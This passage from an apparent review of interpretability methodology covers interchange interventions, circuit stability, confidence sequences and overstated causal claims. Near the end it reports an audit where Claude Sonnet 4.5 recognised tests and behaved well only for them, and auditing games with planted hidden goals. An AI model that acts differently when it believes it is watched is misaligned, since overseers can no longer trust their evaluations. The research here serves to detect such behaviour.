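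They also moved prompts to points throughout the two-dimensional subspace and recorded how the output changed. Prompts with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but moving along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. By contrast, for ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In a related test, the same carry direction could steer Llama's answer by amounts other than 10, which a carry in the tens column would not do.

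The remedies so far therefore catch different errors. Changing the names exposed the map that had learned the untrained model's names. Ablation exposes the parasite in the toy example, but new addition problems would not, because the parasite works on all of them.

### Several explanations of one network

Even if every direction in an alignment affects the output in ordinary runs, the explanation may not be unique. A layer that stores the digits $a$, $b$ and $c$ in separate units fits both the algorithm with $S = a+b$ and the rival with $S' = b+c$, although it hasn't added anything. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), replacing the base's last two units with the source's gives (1, 5, 7) and an output of 13, as the rival predicts. Both algorithms have an IIA of 100% without any rotation.

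Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how common such ambiguity is, using networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for a computer to enumerate every candidate explanation. They found more than one explanation in every case. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. The ambiguity remained when they started from algorithms instead of circuits, because several algorithms could align with one network and one algorithm could align with different subspaces.

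The last ambiguity also follows from the definitions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment map between a given network and a given algorithm is not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that exact agreement between two models under interventions need not show where the network represents each variable. A claim such as "layer 7 holds the sum" therefore needs evidence about location beyond that agreement.

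Researchers can list every algorithm that fits a behaviour only when the network is tiny, so nobody knows how many would fit a particular behaviour of a large one. In practice, they can compare only the algorithms they have thought of.

Non-uniqueness and parasite features are separate problems. As Sutter and colleagues observe, an alignment could be the only one possible and still be parasitic.

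### What an average of 78% can hide

Pîslar and colleagues assigned each input to the algorithm that fitted it best, but left open whether any rule would predict the assignment for a new input. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute

$$o_5 = (o_1 \text{ AND } o_2) \text{ OR } o_3,$$

where $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ record whether certain tokens match or differ. The model reached 99.7% accuracy. They started with an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer, $o_5$, and DAS found a place in layer 7 where it had an IIA of about 78%.

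Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment.
3. Connect two inputs if swapping in either direction gives the predicted output for every variable, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group.

For most inputs in the large group, "$o_1$ AND $o_2$" was false, so the answer was $o_3$. For most of the remaining inputs, "$o_1$ AND $o_2$" was true. Swaps within either group usually worked, but swaps between the groups often failed.

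A short calculation shows why. Suppose the activation in layer 7 carries only $o_3$, and the three conditions are independent and each true half the time. After a swap, the network combines the source's $o_3$ with the base's value of "$o_1$ AND $o_2$". The output is wrong only if the source's $o_3$ is false and the two inputs differ in "$o_1$ AND $o_2$". The probability of this is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{3}{16},$$

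which gives an IIA of about 81%, close to the measured 78%. The score does not mean that the model computes $o_5$ in layer 7 in an unreliable way. It fits a model that reliably carries part of $o_5$.

The classifiers could predict the group for new inputs from either the three truth values or the model's sparse autoencoder features, so the division was not due to chance in the sample. Li and colleagues then added "$o_1$ AND $o_2$" to the algorithm as a separate variable. DAS found a nearly perfect alignment for it, and repeating the method on a weaker, earlier alignment revealed $o_1$.

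Here the researchers already knew the right formula, which made the groups easy to interpret. The method also selects inputs for which the swaps succeed, which partly explains a high IIA within the group. A fair test would measure IIA on new pairs that the classifier assigns to the group.

### A carry variable that the search did not find

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* also looked for the carry, in a model that writes out its working. It studied OLMo-3 7B Instruct on multi-digit addition, after supervised fine-tuning and after all its training. Linear probes could read the carries from the activations about equally well in both versions, but steering along the probes' directions did not change the carry correctly.

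The study then used a form of DAS that learns how many dimensions to swap. It chose pairs of problems with opposite carries into one column, so that a successful swap would change only one digit of the answer. On 64 held-out pairs, the swap produced the complete predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) with the earlier version and eight pairs (12.5%) with the final one. In a separate test, patching all the layer 27 activations for the eight tokens before the column's calculation never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts.

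With eight successes in 64, the true rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 23%. These results support the claim that the tested subspaces and patches do not reliably control the carry, but they do not show that the model lacks a carry variable. The paper lists other explanations, including a computation spread over many places, a non-linear code, the wrong layers or tokens, a poorly optimised search, and a model that does not divide addition into digits and carries.

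If the model has already written down a carry in its working, it could read it from the text at later tokens, and a patch at a few positions would not remove the written carry.

A positive control would help narrow this down. If the same search, with the same number of examples, found a variable the model is known to use at those positions, a weak search would become a less likely explanation. A more flexible map would help less, because it might succeed by finding another parasite feature, as seems to have happened in Llama.

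### Extra tests for a structural claim

A high IIA on held-out pairs is a starting point for these tests:

1. **Simpler and more flexible maps.** Choose the type of map before the search and give the reason for it. Then report how IIA changes with other types.
2. **An untrained copy.** Repeat the whole search on the same architecture with random weights. If the score is just as high, the map may be doing the work.
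3. **Unfamiliar inputs.** Test on names, numbers and templates that played no part in the search, since new combinations of familiar ones may be too easy.
4. **Rival algorithms.** Give each rival its own search with the same type of map.
5. **Ablation of the subspace.** Compare the damage with that from random subspaces of equal size. If there is hardly any, check for backup components before calling the variable parasitic.
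6. **The position of ordinary activations.** Check that inputs with each value of the variable already lie where the intervention produces the corresponding output.
7. **A breakdown of the failures.** Find the inputs on which swaps fail, look for a rule that separates them from the rest, and test that rule on new inputs.
8. **A positive control for a failed search.** Show that the search can find a known variable under the same conditions before treating its failure as evidence of absence.

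## Reporting a causal claim without inflating it

Papers on mechanistic interpretability often describe their results in stronger causal language than their experiments support. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them, using Pearl's three levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. They recorded a gap whenever the wording belonged to a higher level than the method. After excluding one claim that rested on conceptual analysis, they found a gap in 99 of the remaining 185 (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%).

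In 76 of these cases the gap was one level, typically because the paper described a patching result with a word such as "encodes" or "performs". In the other 23 it was two levels, as when a paper concludes from a probe alone that a model encodes something. Claims in abstracts had a gap about as often (53.3%) as claims elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't explain the pattern. One paper wrote that a component "stores" facts but elsewhere wrote that it "mediates factual predictions", which matched its evidence.

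These figures depend heavily on the annotator. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the original classifications with human oversight, and seven language models then repeated them from fixed instructions. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the claim, which is below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% depending on the model. That range is wider than the confidence interval, which accounts only for the choice of papers.

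The coding rules also treated "may encode" as "encodes", and "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit exists. Without the 12 gaps that rest only on conventional wording, the share falls to 47.0%. The study therefore gives a rough idea of how often a reader could take a claim too strongly. It does not show that half the findings are wrong, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it that way.

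Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found none with a section stating the assumptions under which an experiment would identify the claimed cause. Six discussed some assumptions in passing, and four stated none. Three partly examined how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed, but none ran a full test. Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand, and one person coded all ten.

They then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders and again found no such section. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would hardly show whether the main text contains a section on assumptions. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The ten papers are better evidence, but too few to show how common the omission is.

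### A score and the assumptions behind it

Lin and Liu propose a disclosure norm modelled on econometrics, where a paper that claims a causal effect is expected to state the assumptions it relies on. It has five parts:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or a claim of association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the identification strategy, which is the reasoning that leads from the experiment to the cause.
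3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what changes if it fails, or a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

Under this norm, the indirect object identification (IOI) paper would state that its causal claim rests on activation patching and list the three assumptions behind patching, including that the patch opens no parallel pathway. Lin and Liu unfairly fault Wang and colleagues for not engaging with Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel pathways, which appeared in print a year after the IOI paper. A numbered list of assumptions would still have shown readers which one to challenge.

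A score such as faithfulness or interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures what happened under the interventions tested. A good score supports an explanation only if rival explanations would probably have scored lower. If a correct explanation has a 90% chance of passing some test and a wrong one has a 60% chance, passing multiplies the odds that an explanation is correct by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. An explanation that started at even odds would then have a 60% chance of being correct. Testing more prompts does not help if the wrong explanation would pass on those too.

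The table lists four scores with the assumptions that Lin and Liu say they leave untested, and adds a test for each.

| Score | Assumption it leaves untested | How the assumption can fail | A test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery after patching a direction | The patch opens no dormant pathway | The patch changes the answer by a route the network does not normally use | Patch the whole component and compare |
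| Change in behaviour after steering an autoencoder feature | The feature is a basic unit of the model's representation | An autoencoder of another size splits the feature or lacks it | Repeat with autoencoders of several sizes |
| IIA | The search found a variable the network uses | The alignment map supplies the answers itself | Repeat the search on an untrained copy, and test on new names |
| No effect after ablating what a probe found | The ablation removed all the information | Other components hold copies | Train a new probe on later layers after the ablation |

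The autoencoder problem is common. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, builds the comparison with a rival into the claim. If $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of intervening on a variable $C$, and $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect of an intervention made in the same way but without information about $C$, the evidence for the claim is only the difference:

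$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0).$$

The choice of $I_0$ matters a great deal. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions that began with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. In three models, the endorsement raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert at most 1.8% of the time. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation that produces the explanation nevertheless uses the expert's suggestion.

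In one model, a direction in activation space predicted the suggested option with $R^2 = 0.95$, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction matched to the geometry of the activations. Most papers would report no further control. Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction by the same procedure after scrambling the labels, so that it could not represent the suggestion. Intervening on this direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so at most 39% could be specific to the suggestion. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the causal claim is "not established", since the model might use the suggestion through an untested pathway.

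Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate. A control like the scrambled direction is harder to reduce to a formality, because its result can count against the claim.

### Intervals that survive repeated checking

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, separates four ways an explanation can go wrong: estimation error, poor fit, several explanations that fit equally well, and measurement of something other than what the claim is about. A confidence interval addresses only estimation error, and many interpretability papers do not report one.

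Asiaee asks researchers to begin by naming the distribution of inputs and the distribution of interventions, because an interval has to be an interval for some stated average. If the score always lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent trials needed for a half-width of $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 737.8.$$

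A researcher needs 738 trials to estimate the true average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Estimating it to within 0.025 takes four times as many, or 2,952.

This guarantee holds only if the researcher chooses 738 in advance and calculates the interval once. In practice people look at the results after every hundred runs or so and stop when the answer seems clear, and each look is another chance to stop on a misleading result. A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval after every trial, and with 95% probability all of the intervals contain the true value. The simplest version divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points:

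$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}, \qquad b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}.$$

The errors $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$ because $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$. The half-width $b_n$ is 0.109 after 738 trials and does not reach 0.05 until trial 4,172, so being able to check the results along the way requires many more trials.

Asiaee reduces it with a method based on betting. For each candidate average $m$, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the scores $Y_t$ will differ from $m$. After $n$ trials the gambler has

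$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t(Y_t - m)\big),$$

where the gambler chooses the stake $\lambda_t$ before seeing the score. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 5%. The interval at any time consists of the values of $m$ against which the gambler has made less than 20 dollars. It shrinks quickly when the scores vary little. On the IOI task, Asiaee restored the clean outputs of 13 heads and needed 102 trials to establish that average recovery was above 0.90. The simpler sequence needed 1,875.

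A researcher who tests many components also has to correct for the number of tests. The dead salmon in the position paper's title comes from a 2009 brain-scanning study, where standard analysis without this correction found apparent responses to human emotions in the fish. The simplest correction divides $\delta$ by the number of tests. For all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this raises the fixed sample from 738 to 1,732 trials per head.

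#### The same explanation under milder and more severe swaps

Asiaee also shows how much a score can depend on the interventions. The experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits and a compressed version that keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer. In each trial, Asiaee took two images and gave each of the 256 units a probability $p$ of having its value for one image replaced by its value for the other. Asiaee made the corresponding swaps in both networks and measured fidelity as the share of trials in which they predicted the same digit.

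Fidelity was 0.984 when $p$ was 0.1 and about 26 values changed per trial, but it fell to 0.559 when $p$ was 0.5 and about 128 values changed. The second estimate came from 5,000 trials and has a half-width of 0.046, so chance can't account for the drop. Reporting "98% fidelity" without giving $p$ would be correct but misleading. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several severities.

The choice of score also matters more under severe swaps. In a related test with $p = 0.5$, Asiaee measured a fidelity of 0.674 by comparing predicted digits and 0.578 by comparing predicted probabilities, and the intervals did not overlap. With $p$ at 0.2 or below, the choice made no detectable difference.

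A narrow interval around an estimate doesn't validate the explanation. When Asiaee restored only the three name mover heads, the average recovery on IOI was 0.964, and 110 trials were enough to show that the average was above 0.90. But the clean outputs of those heads already carry the right name, so the experiment doesn't test how the network chose it. More trials would narrow the interval without answering that question. Asiaee makes the same distinction between estimating a quantity and identifying the causal structure behind it.

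### Circuits that change with the sample

Circuit searches need a different measure of uncertainty because they return a list of components or connections rather than a number. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measures how much that list changes when the data or the settings change.

In one study of GPT-2 small, the effect of patching a connection varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation often about half the mean. Most automatic circuit searches save time by estimating these effects from gradients, and with one such estimate the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Small changes in the data can therefore move a connection above or below the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit.

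Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times, with replacement, and repeated the circuit search on each resample. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between circuits (shared connections as a fraction of all those in either circuit) was 0.561. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

The search settings can matter even more. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, two versions of the search for the year-comparison task found circuits of 28 and 10 connections. Their overlap was 0.086, which works out to three shared connections. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so their error rates gave almost no reason to prefer either.

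The IOI results for the same model are less informative. Those circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about how stable a faithful circuit would be.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap over at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The measure gives every connection equal weight, so the average may be low even when the core connections stay the same across resamples and only the peripheral ones change.

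Part of the instability is avoidable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, changed how the search scores connections and found circuits that overlapped at least as much as before. Another part seems to come from the models themselves. When Wu et al. searched for a separate circuit on each subject-verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups, so a circuit averaged over both may not describe either one.

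Méloux and colleagues had found a higher overlap of 0.799 when they paraphrased prompts. But they averaged over many prompts before comparing circuits and did not paraphrase the agreement task.

#### Averages that hide opposite effects

An average effect can hide prompts on which the intervention does nothing or has the opposite effect. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal post, describes an example of each. An autoencoder feature seemed important for IOI as a whole but took part only when the repeated name came first in the opening clause. With a steering vector for belief in gun rights, the average result rose smoothly with the vector's strength, but a significant fraction of individual examples moved in the wrong direction.

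A confidence interval for the mean doesn't show whether an intervention has opposite effects on different prompts. If an intervention raises the logit difference by 1 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 40%, the mean effect is +0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.98. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.98/√1,000 ≈ 0.031, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.26. The interval excludes zero even though the intervention lowered the logit difference on 400 prompts.

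Reporting the standard deviation and the share of reversed effects would reveal the problem. Separate results for each template would also reveal it, if the researcher chose the templates before seeing the results. The post warns that dividing the data until the variation disappears is another way to fool oneself, and any division found this way needs testing on new prompts.

Percentages for single prompts can make a circuit's failures look larger than they are. Wu and colleagues found that a circuit's most extreme scores usually came from near-zero denominators, so reporting the difference in the original units helps readers avoid mistaking those scores for dramatic failures.

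### The objection from pragmatic interpretability

All this takes a lot of work, and some researchers doubt that it is the right work to do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argues for measuring progress by proxy tasks, which have an objective result and are chosen so that success would be real evidence of progress towards making advanced AI go well. Its summary recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or steering, and adding complexity only when they fail.

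The team argues from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, improving how accurately they reconstructed activations from few features, and later judged that these accuracy scores had taught it little. It learned more by testing whether probes built on the features would work better on unfamiliar data, which they mostly did not.

The post's main example is an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tests had found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour, but the model was recognising the tests and behaving well for them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. This important finding didn't require a circuit, an alignment map or a theory of how the model recognises a test.

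Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. As evidence, they cite the failure of autoencoder probes on unfamiliar data, which the DeepMind team also uses as an example of a proxy task exposing a weakness that reconstruction scores had not revealed. The team's reading is compatible with that of Joshi and colleagues, who consider the failure predictable because nothing in the training data determined which features ought to generalise.

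The evidence a causal claim needs depends on what it concludes. "Subtracting this vector raised the measured rate from 0% to about 8%" needs the experiment and a control vector of the same length. "This model would misbehave about 8% of the time if it thought nobody was testing it" also requires that subtracting the vector completely removed the model's awareness of being tested and changed nothing else that affects the behaviour. The post says only that the vector partly solved the problem.

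Barez and colleagues describe another proxy task that involves a similar step. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and teams who did not know the goal tried to discover it. The organisers could check the teams' answers because they had planted the goal. Nobody could check the answer for a goal that arose by itself, so relying on the audit there would mean assuming that its success with planted goals carries over to natural ones. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state this kind of transfer assumption.

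*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* combines the two positions. It accepts that an explanation is a simplified model whose worth depends on how well it answers a chosen set of questions. But it also asks researchers to state those questions, report the uncertainty, and compare the result with what the same method produces on a randomised network. The pragmatic objection is a good reason not to make some structural claims, but it doesn't lower the standard for the claims a paper does make.

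### A checklist

The following list combines recommendations from Joshi and colleagues, Lin and Liu, Asiaee, Méloux and colleagues, and Eftekharizadeh. Researchers reporting an exploratory study can leave items open if they say which ones.

1. Write down the quantity measured, including the component, the token positions, the replacement value, the metric and what the rest of the network was free to do.
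2. Describe how you drew the inputs and the interventions, and repeat the test with interventions of a different severity.
3. Say which prompts you used to find the component and which to test it.
4. Give the number of trials and say whether you fixed it in advance. If you checked the results along the way, use a confidence sequence.
5. Give the number of components you tested, and correct the intervals for it.
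6. Report the standard deviation, the share of prompts with the opposite effect, and the result for each template.
7. For a circuit, repeat the search on at least 100 resamples and report the overlap. Say which settings change the circuit.
8. Run a control that goes through the same procedure without information about the variable, and report the excess over it. Check that the two edits are about the same size.
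9. List the assumptions that lead from the measured effect to the mechanism, with a test or a possible contrary finding for each.
10. Name the explanations that the results do not rule out.
11. State the model, task and kind of prompt to which the claim applies.
12. Choose the verb last. If it implies more than the items above support, change the verb or run another experiment.

### One sentence rewritten as four claims

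A summary of the IOI circuit might say:

> The S-inhibition heads are the mechanism GPT-2 small uses to detect the repeated name and avoid it.

"The mechanism" suggests that no other heads could do the same job. "Detect" is inaccurate because the duplicate token and induction heads do that work earlier. "Uses" could be a claim about necessity, structure or both. The table replaces the sentence with four sentences that an experiment could support.

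| Claim | Rewritten sentence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | "Replacing head 8.6's output with its value from a sentence with three unrelated names lowered the mean logit difference by 1.21 on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs." | Noising, with an interval, random heads for comparison and a test on unrelated tasks |
| Sufficiency | "Restoring the clean outputs of the four S-inhibition heads fully repaired the logit difference after we changed the second name, with the rest of the network running." | Denoising, with each name's logit reported separately and a source that lacks the relevant signal |
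| Transfer | "In sentences of a new form, outputs copied from IOI prompts lowered the score of the name in the same position as the source's repeated name." | Patching into the new sentences, with matched sources that repeat the other name |
| Structural | "Swapping the outputs of heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 changed the logit difference roughly as an algorithm that stores the repeated name's position predicts." | Interchange interventions on new names, a rival algorithm that stores the name itself, and the same search on an untrained copy |

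The necessity sentence is based on a measurement by Vaidyanathan and colleagues for one head. A sentence about all four heads would require noising them together, because heads interact and their separate effects may not add up. The sufficiency sentence is based on a result from Zhang and Nanda, and it must specify how they corrupted the prompt, because recovery was only about half as large with random noise.

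The transfer sentence is a prediction. A researcher could test it by patching the heads' outputs into "Mary and John were at the concert. The singer waved to", where neither name occurs twice. One source would be "When Alice and Bob went to the park, Alice gave a ring to", and the other would be the same sentence with "Bob gave" in place of "Alice gave". If the position signal transfers, the first source should make "Mary" less likely relative to "John" than the second does. Neither source mentions Mary or John, so a copied name could not produce the difference. If the two sources gave the same result, the accurate report would be that the heads' outputs had no such effect in this kind of sentence.

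The structural claim relies on how the *MIB* benchmark aligns those three heads with position. If a paper uses the word "roughly", the typical error, about 1.6 logits, should appear next to it.
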